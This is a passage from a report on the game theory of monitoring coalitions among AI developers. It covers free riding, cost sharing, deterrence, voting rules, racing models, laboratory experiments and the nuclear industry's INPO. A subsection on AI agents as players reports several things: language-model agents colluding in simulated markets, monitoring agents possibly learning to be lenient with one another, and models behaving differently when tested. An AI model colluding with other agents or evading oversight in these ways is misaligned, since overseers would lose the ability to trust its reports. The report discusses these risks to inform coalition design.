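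Neither model determines which three developers would join, since each would prefer the other five to do the work. FAO's chapter notes that differences between countries make it easier to settle who joins, because some gain more from joining than others. The same could be true of developers. One with far more customers than the rest might value each member's monitoring at more than 1, and would then monitor even if nobody joined it.

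Barrett (1998) warns that the theory must be applied to companies with care. Where companies can legally cooperate, they can sign a contract and ask a court to enforce it, so the agreement need not be self-enforcing. But a contract binds only the developers that sign it. If A to E commit to monitoring for ten years, F can receive 2.0 a year without the risk that they will stop. A binding contract can therefore make refusing to join more attractive, even though it makes leaving harder.

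### Making membership worth more

Many treaties contain a *minimum-participation clause*, under which the agreement takes effect only once enough parties have joined. In the six-developer example, a minimum of three protects the first developer to sign from giving up 1 to gain 0.4. A minimum of six seems even better, because each developer would apparently choose between a net gain of 1.4 from joining and nothing from refusing.

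But if F refuses anyway, the other five can still net 1.0 each by dropping the clause and going ahead, and F then gets 2.0. F will join only if it believes that the others would rather give up that 1.0 than let it free ride. With a minimum of three, the threat is believable because the two remaining members would lose by continuing. In practice, most treaties end up with more parties than their minimum. Barrett thinks this suggests that the clauses mostly help countries coordinate and do less to deter free riding.

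Reserving some of the benefits for members changes the outcome more. Suppose outsiders hear about a fault but don't receive the test that reproduces it, so that each member's monitoring is worth only 0.2 to an outsider. If three developers are already members, a fourth gets 0.6 whether it joins or not. A fifth gets 1.0 by joining and 0.8 by staying out. A sixth gets 1.4 by joining and 1.0 by staying out, so once all six are members, none gains by leaving.

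If outsiders get 0.24 instead of 0.2, coalitions of three and of six are both stable, and the developers could get stuck at three. A minimum-participation clause does help here. If the agreement takes effect only once five developers have joined, the sixth gains by joining too. None of the five gains by leaving, even if the other four would carry on, so the clause no longer depends on a threat to disband that nobody believes.

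A small reward for joining can also shrink the coalition. Suppose outsiders again get the full 0.4, but each member receives a bonus of 0.5, perhaps from customers who prefer members. Two members would then net 0.3 each, so they would carry on without a third. The third gets 0.7 by staying and 0.8 by leaving, so it leaves, and the stable coalition falls from three to two. A bonus above 0.6 would bring in all six, because each would gain by joining whatever the others did.

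Withholding urgent warnings from outsiders would leave their products unsafe, which defeats the purpose of monitoring. A coalition would do better to reserve benefits such as test tools, pooled statistics or help with repairs for its members. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) goes much further, sketching a consortium of companies and governments with three tiers. Core members would share their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and vote on major decisions, associate members would get delayed access and limited votes, and observers could take part in some activities. Access to rivals' weights would be a powerful reason to join. But sharing weights would also pass any dangerous capability in one member's model to all the others, and a developer in the lead would be giving away its main asset.

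The three members could also pay a fourth developer to join. Its monitoring would be worth 1.2 to the other three combined, and joining would leave it 0.6 worse off, so a payment of 0.7 would benefit all four. But a member that pays its 0.23 share would do better to leave and wait for someone to pay it to rejoin.

### Dividing the bill

Members must also divide the cost of anything they run together, such as a shared testing laboratory. Suppose that, working alone, A would pay 3 for the tests it needs, B would pay 6 and C would pay 12. Each larger set of tests covers the smaller ones, so a laboratory for all three costs 12. If they split this equally, each pays 4, and A would leave because it can buy its own tests for 3.

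The *Shapley value*, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, charges each member the average of what it adds to the bill over every order in which the members could join:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| **Average** | **1** | **2.5** | **8.5** |

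Each developer now pays less than it would alone, and no two of them could save money by setting up a laboratory without the third. However, the method relies on developers to report their testing needs honestly, even though a developer that understates them pays less.

Shapley shares don't prevent free riding. In the six-developer example all members are identical, so each one's share is still 1, and an outsider still pays nothing. Shapley shares can keep small members from leaving over an unfair bill, but they can't attract a developer that gets the same warnings free.

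### How much detection deters cheating

A developer can also join, collect the benefits and secretly break the rules. Suppose the members meet every quarter, and a member that cheats gains *G* in that quarter. The others detect the cheating with probability *q*. If they do, cooperation ends for good, and the cheater loses *L* in every later quarter. Let *d* be the weight that a member gives to the next quarter compared with this one. The loss from detection is then

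*dL* + *d*²*L* + *d*³*L* + … = *dL* / (1 − *d*),

and cheating doesn't pay if

*G* ≤ *d* · *q* · *L* / (1 − *d*).

Checking a single quarter is enough, because a cheater that escapes detection faces the same choice again in the next quarter. The condition resembles the one in the previous section for reporting an incident, except that the value of future cooperation replaces the fine.

Suppose *G* and *L* are both 2. If *d* is 0.8, the future loss is worth 8, so a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter. If *d* is 0.9, about 11% is enough. If *d* is 0.5, the future loss is worth only 2, so detection must be certain, and below 0.5 even that isn't enough.

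Impatience lowers *d*, and so does expecting the race to end soon. Suppose a developer would otherwise have a *d* of 0.95. If it sees a 10% chance each quarter that some company wins outright and the coalition stops mattering, its *d* falls to 0.855 and deterring it takes a 17% chance of detection. If it sees a 50% chance, its *d* falls to 0.475 and even certain detection would not deter it. Pooling detections raises *q*, but the coalition may weaken when its members think the most dangerous systems are close.

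Young derives a similar condition for companies and states, in which cooperation lasts if *d* is at least *G* / (*G* + *L*). Young assumes that an audit detects a cheater 80% of the time, but the proof sketch uses a theorem that assumes everybody sees every violation. With the figures above, perfect detection requires a *d* of 0.5, and 80% detection requires 0.56. If detection stays at 80% but the auditor visits only one developer in four each quarter, *q* falls to 20% and the required *d* rises to 0.83.

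### False alarms that end cooperation

Members may also believe that somebody cheated when nobody did. In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled cartels whose members can see the market price but not one another's sales. A low price may mean that a member is secretly selling more, or just that demand is weak. To deter cheating, the members have to start a price war whenever the price falls far enough, so price wars break out even though every member is keeping to the agreement.

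In a monitoring coalition, let *f* be the probability of a false alarm in a quarter when everyone behaves. Cheating then raises the chance of a breakdown from *f* to *q*, and cooperation is worth less in the first place because it may end by accident. The condition becomes

*G* ≤ (*q* − *f*) · *d* · *L* / (1 − *d*(1 − *f*)).

The example of the five developers from earlier sections shows how the voting rule affects deterrence. Suppose the developers judge one episode each quarter, all vote honestly, and end cooperation after any finding of cheating. As before, *G* and *L* are 2 and *d* is 0.8.

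| Flags needed | Cheating detected | Detection needed to deter | Average time until a false breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.0% | impossible | 2.4 quarters |
| 2 of 5 | 91.3% | 41% | 12 quarters |
| 3 of 5 | 68.3% | 27% | 117 quarters |
| 4 of 5 | 33.7% | 25% | over 2,000 quarters |
| 5 of 5 | 7.8% | 25% | over 100,000 quarters |

The one-flag rule catches almost every cheater but doesn't deter cheating, because honest members still face a 41% chance of punishment. The four-of-five rule deters cheating even with much weaker detection. But if the accused member always votes to clear itself, the four-of-five rule no longer detects enough cheating to deter it, while the three-of-five rule still does.

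Punishment can be temporary. In Green and Porter's model, the price war ends after a fixed time and the cartel resumes. Under the three-of-five rule, suspending cooperation for three quarters would be enough to deter cheating, and a false alarm would do far less damage than if cooperation ended permanently.

### Whether members would carry out the threat

If detection deters cheating, all six developers might be able to cooperate. When all six monitor, a member that secretly stops saves 1 but loses the 0.4 that its own monitoring was worth to it, for a net gain of 0.6. If the others find out and everybody stops monitoring, it loses 1.4 a quarter. With a *d* of 0.8, an 11% chance of detection is enough to deter it.

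The threat to punish F is weak because, once F has cheated, A to E each lose 1.4 a quarter for as long as they refuse to cooperate. They would all do better to forgive F and start again, and F knows it. Barrett's 1998 paper therefore allows only punishments that the others would want to carry out. The best strategy it finds requires the cheater to cooperate for a while when the others do not. The others then get 0.4 each from F's monitoring, so they prefer punishing F to forgiving it only if full cooperation is worth no more than 0.4 to each of them. That is true with three members, who net 0.2 each, but not with four, who net 0.6. The limit is therefore three members again, even with perfect detection and very patient members.

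The threat to expel F while the others carry on is more credible, since they would lose only F's monitoring. But if outsiders get the full benefit, expulsion would reward F, which would get 2.0 a quarter instead of 1.4. If some benefits are reserved for members, so that outsiders get only half the value, F's payoff after expulsion falls to 1.0, and a 37.5% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The other five would still be tempted to readmit F, because each would get 0.4 more. A fixed exclusion period, enforced by an outside auditor under its contract with each member, might help them resist.

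### Models of racing companies

Most formal work on AI races is about how much care competitors take and leaves out who joins a coalition. In the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, several development teams race to build the first powerful AI. A team that takes more care is less likely to cause a disaster but also less likely to win. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much each minds a rival's success. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, or about their own.

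A two-team case shows why. Suppose each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each team chooses a level of care from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. The team with the higher value of skill minus care wins, and each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows either skill level, both choose a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both skill levels, the stronger team's care can be no higher than its lead in skill, or its rival could win by taking less care. That lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

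This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that restraint is easier when rivals can see each other's progress. The difference is that the 2016 teams choose only once, so they learn only how close the race is, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. A coalition can share evidence of unsafe behaviour without revealing how far each member's next model has advanced, and the 2016 result is a reason to keep such details out of incident reports when they aren't needed.

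Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, also model development teams, which copy whichever strategy has been more successful. Safe teams pay for precautions and advance at speed 1, and unsafe teams advance at a higher speed *s*. If a disaster happens, only the team that took the risk loses its gains, so the model leaves out harm to everyone else. When the final prize is large, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster:

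- Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), teams choose safety without any outside pressure.
- Between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), safety would be better for the teams as a whole, but most of them take the risk.
- Below 1 − 1/*s*, taking the risk is better for the teams as a whole, and they take it.

If unsafe teams are 50% faster, the middle range covers disaster probabilities from 33% to 78%. Copying a rival's last move doesn't help there, but safety prevails throughout the range if safe teams are willing to punish an unsafe rival by halting its progress along with their own. When the risk is low, though, this punishment can slow useful work. Rewards, such as safe teams sharing knowledge or staff with one another, avoid that problem and can increase both speed and safety in several of the scenarios.

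In later work from 2022, Han and co-authors let teams decide whether to sign a binding safety pledge, and punished only signatories that broke it. This gave good results even where punishing all risky conduct would have held back harmless innovation. The finding offers some support for voluntary coalitions that punish members for breaking their commitments.

How a coalition pays its monitors also affects how carefully they monitor. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to the race and lets AI companies see how much effort a regulator makes before deciding how safe to be. Rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe companies removes their incentive to stay careful, because careful monitoring deters the companies and leaves the regulators with no catches to be paid for. The paper recommends paying regulators except when they miss unsafe behaviour that they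 should have caught. The same could work for a coalition's auditor if someone else can find what the auditor missed, perhaps by planting episodes of unsafe behaviour.

The newest model of deals between developers is *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026). In it, all racing labs suffer the same damage, *D*, if safety research falls short, so *D* affects whether racing is worthwhile but not whether a lab prefers to lead or follow. Suppose the chance of a safe outcome is 50%, the leader gets 80% of the value and pays development costs of 1, and *D* is 10. A lab would prefer leading to following once the technology is worth more than 3.3, but leading is profitable only above 15. At a value of 10, the leader expects to lose 2 and the follower 4, so each lab still tries to lead.

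Labs in this position could gain from a deal to slow down and share the results. The paper argues that having few labs makes it easier to find partners and notice violations, but that each deal still takes resources to set up and verify. In the paper, the partners in each deal check each other, without a third party. Six developers would need 15 deals to cover every pair, compared with six if each signed with the same auditor.

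### Models of racing states

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models a race between two identical countries. Each chooses between a normal pace and a faster one with fewer precautions. The first to build artificial general intelligence gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either country speeds up, both suffer the same loss, *c*. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival speeds up comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

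A country that speeds up alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both speed up. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.3, the gain is 16, so a shared cost *c* of 10 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a *c* of 20 makes restraint possible.

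In the repeated version, the countries choose again in each round until one of them succeeds, and a single violation ends restraint for good. Suppose *c* is 10, and a country earns 3 in each unsuccessful round if both show restraint, 2 if both race, and 4 if it races alone. Restraint can then last if the chance of success per round is 10%, but not if it exceeds about 62%. Abraham and colleagues note that this punishment works only if each country can detect the other's violations, which their calculation assumes.

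*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds the cost of monitoring. In its model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both pause work on more capable systems. Each gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered and 1.0 from an open race. If the other side discovers the advance in time, it resumes its own programme and the cheater gets 1.0. A 32% chance of timely discovery therefore removes the expected gain from cheating, though a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

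The other side has to discover the advance before the follower catches up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause while the models don't improve, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 if it starts after 12 months and 5.7 if it starts after 24. Monitoring must therefore become more intensive to achieve the same 32% chance of detection in less time. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and will pay no more than that for monitoring, which in Gan's example costs each country 0.86 at the start, 1.46 at month 18 and 1.80 at month 24.

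| Change to the example | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |
| Resuming work takes two months instead of none | month 10.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | month 25.5 |

These dates illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts. Gan says the values placed on survival and control aren't based on evidence. Racing also remains an equilibrium throughout. The model assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself, although in the example the leader would still reach the final level of capability first. When Gan uses the much higher chance of catastrophe from the scenario behind the model, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race looks so dangerous that the leader would prefer to keep waiting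 after discovering a violation, so its threat to resume work isn't believable.

The more alike the rivals are, the less time they have to respond. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind the leader but with as much computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would agree to pay for at the original price. If monitoring cost half as much, they could at least begin an agreement. Gan's players are states, but competing developers are often just as closely matched, so a coalition of developers may depend even more on detecting violations quickly and cheaply.

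## Experiments with people and with AI agents

In most of the models in the last three sections, each member cares only about its own payoff. People who play similar games for real money in laboratory experiments often behave differently. Many pay to punish free riders even when they gain nothing by it, and many turn down a profitable agreement if it lets somebody else benefit without contributing.

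### Paying to punish free riders

In theory, a threat to punish is weak if carrying it out hurts the punisher. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) tested whether people punish anyway. Fehr and Gächter put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round, to keep or to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to every member, so it returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the student who contributed it.

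Each student played ten rounds of this basic game and ten rounds of a version with punishment. In the second version, members saw what each of the others had contributed and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. One punishment point took away 10% of a member's earnings for the round and cost the punisher 1 token. Ten points took away all of the member's earnings for the round and cost 30 tokens.

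Suppose three members contribute all their tokens and the fourth contributes none. The fourth earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. If each of the three assigns the fourth one point, its earnings fall to 30.8, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing all its tokens. Punishment therefore costs the group little, but a selfish contributor would leave it to the other two.

The students did punish, and contributions rose sharply:

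| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same four people throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The second row is the harder test, because a punisher was very unlikely to meet the same three people again. Fehr and Gächter also ran sessions in which nobody met anyone twice, and found no significant difference in contributions. In the fixed groups, a member who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received a mean of 6.8 punishment points, and so lost about two thirds of that round's earnings. Members of these groups who were punished for giving less than all their tokens gave more in the next round 89% of the time.

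In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that could not. Those with fixed membership were ahead by the fourth round and those with changing membership by the ninth. By the tenth round, they earned roughly 20% and 10% more, respectively. A monitoring coalition that fell apart over its first few disputes would have taken the early losses from punishment without getting the later gains.

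Two features of the design made punishment easier than it would be for developers. Everyone saw what the others had contributed, with no misses or false alarms, and nobody learnt who had punished them, so they couldn't retaliate against the punisher. But in a coalition of five, E could probably guess who had accused it, unless a neutral intermediary had kept the accuser's name secret.

The students could also punish one person without ending cooperation for the rest. That makes their points more like a fine than like the threat in the previous section, where A to E would all stop monitoring to punish F.

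Fehr and Gächter think the punishers acted out of anger. They asked other people to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 when the rest had contributed between 14 and 18. Their anger averaged 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 when the rest had contributed only 3 to 7. Executives may get angry too, but they might have to convince people who aren't angry that punishing a rival is worth the expense.

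### Voting for an institution that binds its members

The previous section's example of six developers had a stable coalition of three, with the other three benefiting for nothing. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people form such partial coalitions. Their experiment at the University of Amsterdam had 164 subjects, of whom 88 could form an organisation and 76 played the basic game for comparison. They played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, again with 20 tokens each. Each round of the main game had three stages:

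1. Each person said whether they were willing to join an organisation.
2. The willing learnt how many they were and voted on whether to go ahead. The organisation formed only if all of them agreed.
3. Members had to contribute all 20 tokens and shared a fixed cost of 2. Outsiders contributed whatever they liked.

In one version of the game, each token put into the project paid 0.4 to every player, so an organisation was worth joining only if it had at least three members. The earnings below are for the case where outsiders contribute nothing.

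| Willing members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | Share of votes to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.0 | 36.0 | 3% |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44.0 | 23% |
| 4 | 31.5 | – | 69% |

Each person would earn 20 if nobody contributed, so three selfish members should accept 23.3 each, even though the outsider gets 44. But most groups of three turned this down. Of the 95 organisations that formed in this version, 79 included all four people and only 15 had three members.

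Kosfeld and colleagues attribute these refusals mainly to a dislike of unfairness. But that dislike was less common than the 23% success rate suggests, because under the unanimity rule one objector could block the other two. If the three decided independently, each accepted about 61% of the time.

People also gave up less by refusing than the table suggests. When no organisation formed, they still contributed 4.2 tokens on average and earned about 22.5 each, only 0.8 less than members of a three-person organisation. The other version of the game is better evidence for the fairness explanation, because refusing meant giving up more. Each token contributed gave every player 0.65, so members of a three-person organisation earned 38.3 each, compared with about 33.6 when no organisation formed. Even so, people went ahead with only 37% of these three-person organisations, compared with 91% when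 all four were willing.

People may also have refused as a bargaining tactic. The same four people met for 20 rounds, so three of them could turn down a partial organisation to push the fourth into joining later. If so, the tactic may have worked, since organisations of all four became more common over time while smaller ones did not.

These refusals matter for minimum-participation clauses. In theory, F can ignore a minimum of six because the other five would do better to go ahead without F. If F's rivals behave like the people in Amsterdam, they might refuse to do so, which would give F more reason to join. Such refusals also make it more likely that no organisation forms. In the 0.4 version, one formed in only 43% of rounds.

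Groups that could form organisations nevertheless did better overall. In the 0.4 version, average contributions were 10.6 tokens, compared with 5.0 in the basic game. In the 0.65 version, they were 14.1 compared with 12.4, a difference that could be due to chance. People in that version already contributed a lot without an organisation.

None of this tests detection, because members could not cheat. In a further treatment with 52 other subjects, members could withhold tokens and take a penalty instead. They learnt more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same. This treatment did not test detection either, because cheating was always caught and penalised automatically.

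### Juries in the laboratory

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts that under unanimity, members will vote "unsafe" against their own evidence and the group will then condemn more of the innocent. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, supported the first prediction but not the second. Subjects in groups of three or six each received a private clue that was right 70% of the time, then voted under majority rule or unanimity, in some cases after a straw poll. Many voted against their own clues under unanimity, but the groups wrongly convicted less often than under majority rule.

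The example of the five developers shows how both can be true. In the equilibrium worked out earlier, a member whose monitor is silent votes "unsafe" 68% of the time, and the coalition wrongly condemns 18.3% of safe episodes. Suppose instead that members with silent monitors vote "unsafe" only 50% of the time. Each member then votes "unsafe" on 55% of safe episodes, but all five do so on only 5%, fewer than the 8.1% wrongly condemned under a two-of-five rule with honest votes. A small change in each member's behaviour has a large effect because all five must vote "unsafe" to condemn an episode, so their probabilities are multiplied together.

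Under unanimity, the coalition would still catch only 33% of unsafe episodes, compared with 91% under the two-of-five rule. The experiment therefore weakens the claim that unanimity makes false accusations more likely, but gives no reason to think that it detects unsafe behaviour reliably.

In most jury experiments, subjects know exactly how reliable their clues are, whereas developers would have only a rough idea of how good their monitors are. Li and Suzuki (2015) withheld this information from subjects in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* and found that they still voted strategically. So a coalition shouldn't expect honest votes just because its members don't know exactly how reliable their monitors are.

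In both experiments, all the voters wanted a correct verdict. Neither experiment included an accused member voting on its own case or a rival who gained from a conviction, the voters a coalition of competitors has most reason to worry about.

### Fines, leniency and rewards

In price-fixing experiments, people can gain by hiding something together. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008; final version 2012), pairs of subjects played rival firms that chose prices from 0 to 12. Each firm earned 100 if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. But a firm that undercut its partner by charging 7 earned 296 and left the partner with 20.

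Before choosing prices, the two could agree to talk about them, which counted as forming a cartel. Where the law banned cartels, an authority might discover one by chance, and either firm could report it. A firm could do this before its partner saw its price, so it could undercut the partner and report the cartel at the same time. The experiment compared four sets of rules:

| Rules | Cartels formed | Average prices |
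|---|---|---|
| No ban | most | (baseline) |
| Fines only | fewer | higher than with no ban |
| Fines, with leniency for the first to report | fewer still | lower than with fines only, but not lower than with no ban |
| Fines, with a reward for reporting | some, mostly to collect the reward | competitive |

Prices rose under fines alone because the remaining cartels became stronger. Subjects reported partners who undercut them, even though they had to pay a fine themselves, and this threat kept prices high. Developers that had covered up incidents for one another could use the same threat to enforce a wider pact of silence. A coalition that fines everyone involved in a cover-up, including whoever reports it, may therefore have fewer but more durable cover-ups.

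Leniency led firms to report a cartel when they left it, instead of reporting to punish a partner who had left. After a firm undercut its partner and reported their cartel, the two almost never formed another. The cartels that survived were still more stable than cartels formed when there was no ban, perhaps because subjects expected very low prices after a betrayal.

Rewards had the greatest effect, but they also led some subjects to form cartels so that they could report their partners and collect the money. A monitoring coalition that paid for reports might similarly tempt one developer to draw another into a violation, so it would need to check how any reported violation began.

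*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) reports a later experiment on why leniency works. When the first to report escaped punishment, a high fine deterred cartels even if the authority had no chance of discovering them by itself. The main reason was that each subject feared the partner would report first. Without leniency, the chance of discovery mattered more.

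In the earlier example where A and B both hid an incident, the size of the fine strongly affects whether A should report. Reporting first costs 6, reporting second costs 30, and each has an even chance of being first if both report. If nobody else can discover the incident, A should report when it thinks B is more than one third likely to do so. Raising the penalty from 30 to 60 lowers that threshold to 18%.

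Leniency may therefore work well against cover-ups that involve several developers. But it works by making partners distrust each other, and a monitoring coalition needs its members to trust each other enough to share logs. The coalition could limit the damage to trust by offering leniency only for concealed incidents and keeping ordinary fault reports free of penalties.

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on some of these points. Bigoni and colleagues discuss one by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, in which three firms met only once and rewards deterred no more cartels than leniency did. In another, by Hinloopen and Soetevent, leniency lowered prices but didn't stop convicted cartels from forming again. Location may also matter, since an earlier version of the 2012 paper, by Spagnolo, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2009), found differences between sessions in Stockholm and Rome.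 The direction of these effects is useful evidence for a coalition, but their size probably depends on details of the experiments that wouldn't apply to any coalition.

### AI agents as players

Researchers have also run such games with AI agents instead of people. These experiments are relevant to a monitoring coalition if its members use agents for monitoring, because one developer's agent would then have to decide whether to report another developer's agent. No experiment described here tests that decision directly. The closest ones concern shared resources and punishment. The researchers chose the payoffs in these games, so the results illustrate how agents can behave but don't measure how they would behave in a real coalition.

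The best-known early example is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues described in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Groups of agents shared a resource such as a lake of fish, which recovered each month unless they took too much. Only the most capable of the 15 language models kept the resource going, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to one another, and when they were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

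Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, added costly punishment to a game in which agents could give resources to one another. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents cooperated more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents, and only the Claude groups earned more when they could punish. The option to punish helped nearly every group of students in the Zurich experiments, but it may help only some models.

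*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, is closer to the Amsterdam experiment because it let agents choose between groups with and without sanctions. Some ordinary language models kept up high levels of cooperation, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series, which work through a problem at length before answering, often did badly. In GovSim the more capable models had cooperated better, so there is no simple trend to extend to newer models. Most of the models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with far more capable ones, so the results are weak evidence of how current agents would treat one another.

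Agents might also work together against the people who rely on them. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites simulated markets in which language-model agents divided up products or reduced competition without being told to. Each agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, so testing any single agent might have found nothing wrong.

In a coalition, monitoring agents that had learnt to be lenient with one another would all report "safe". Their votes would look the same as honest agreement or the correlated errors of models with similar training. Planting episodes of unsafe behaviour could show that the agents were failing to report it, but not whether they were doing so deliberately.

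Pierucci and colleagues propose a "governance graph", a set of explicit rules outside the agents. It defines who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how the system records and reviews evidence. The rules are meant to make compliance an agent's best choice even if training has not given it a preference for complying. The argument in *Institutional AI* is theoretical, and the penalties, like any others, depend on somebody observing the violation.

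Pierucci and colleagues also point to evidence that models can behave differently when they are being tested. Students know that they are in an experiment too, but they keep the money they win. An agent's tokens have value to it only because of the prompt, so it is hard to tell whether an agent that punishes a free rider is pursuing a goal or playing the part implied by the prompt.

### From the laboratory to a few large companies

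Subjects earned about $34 on average in Fehr and Gächter's experiment and about €24 in Amsterdam, for roughly two hours. A developer deciding whether to report a fault may have a product launch at stake. People who will give up a small sum to punish a stranger might not give up a quarter's revenue, and a company's lawyers would probably influence its decision.

The games were also short, and in most of them the players knew when the game would end. In the 0.4 version of the Amsterdam game, average contributions reached 15.3 tokens in round 18 and then fell to 11 in the last round. Developers don't know when their race will end, and ten or twenty rounds played in an afternoon can't show how well a coalition would last over several years.

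Most importantly, the subjects were anonymous and equal. When four people each have 20 tokens and the same returns, the fair contribution is obvious, and everyone can see who gives less. A monitoring coalition might contain one developer with ten times another's customers, a cloud provider that rents computers to both, and an evaluator that depends on all of them for access. The smaller developer might think equal fees are unfair, and the larger one might think fees based on size are unfair. If people turn down agreements they consider unfair, such a group could fail to form a coalition even when every member wants one.

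## The record of joint monitoring in other industries

In other industries, companies of very different sizes have taken part in joint monitoring for decades. Four American schemes are documented well enough to compare. One inspects nuclear power plants, one sets safety codes for chemical companies, one collects confidential reports from aviation workers, and one regulates stockbrokers. They differ in who detects problems, who sees the results and what happens to violators. The evidence that they work is much stronger for some than for others.

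### Nuclear plants: private ratings and a public regulator

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the utilities that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. They had good reason to worry about one another's plants, since another accident could have turned the public and the government against all of them. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all other reactors must also contribute, and could now owe more than $100 million per reactor. Rees (1994) named his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this mutual dependence.

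INPO's teams inspect each plant periodically. The institute also accredits training programmes, analyses incidents and shares the lessons with its members, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Utility executives make up INPO's board, but 9 to 15 professionals, mostly from outside the industry, advise it. The NRC has called the arrangement unusual because the utilities oversee INPO but have also given it authority to put pressure on each of them.

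The ratings are confidential, but a company's competitors hear about them. Chief executives must attend a meeting about the plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said he always knew more about his company's two reactors than about two of its coal-fired units.

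A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets them. Devanney, a blogger who thinks highly of INPO and poorly of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Since premiums can rise without anyone catching a specific violation, a plant has a reason to fix a weak safety programme before anything goes wrong.

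If private pressure fails, INPO can turn to the regulator. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. The NRC also publishes its own grades, so the public doesn't have to rely on INPO. According to Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024), the NRC has graded each reactor every quarter since 2000, using its inspectors' findings and nearly two dozen indicators that the owners submit. It places each reactor in one of five columns, and those in the worse columns get more scrutiny.

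Nuclear plants performed much better after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995, according to industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). Claims Journal reports that reactors ran about 60% of the time after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time three decades later. Running time measures reliability more than safety, although a well-maintained plant is likely to do better on both.

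INPO's contribution to the improvement is hard to estimate because every US plant belongs to it, which leaves no non-members to compare, and because the NRC was tightening its own rules over the same period. Even *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's lobby group, NEI, credits the utilities and the NRC as well as INPO for the previous two decades of improvement.

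Having two monitors also did not prevent a serious near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors were worried enough about corrosion to prepare an emergency shutdown order, but senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. In February 2002, workers checking the reactor found that leaking fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the vessel's steel. INPO's periodic inspections had not stopped the corrosion either.

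### Chemical companies: codes without penalties

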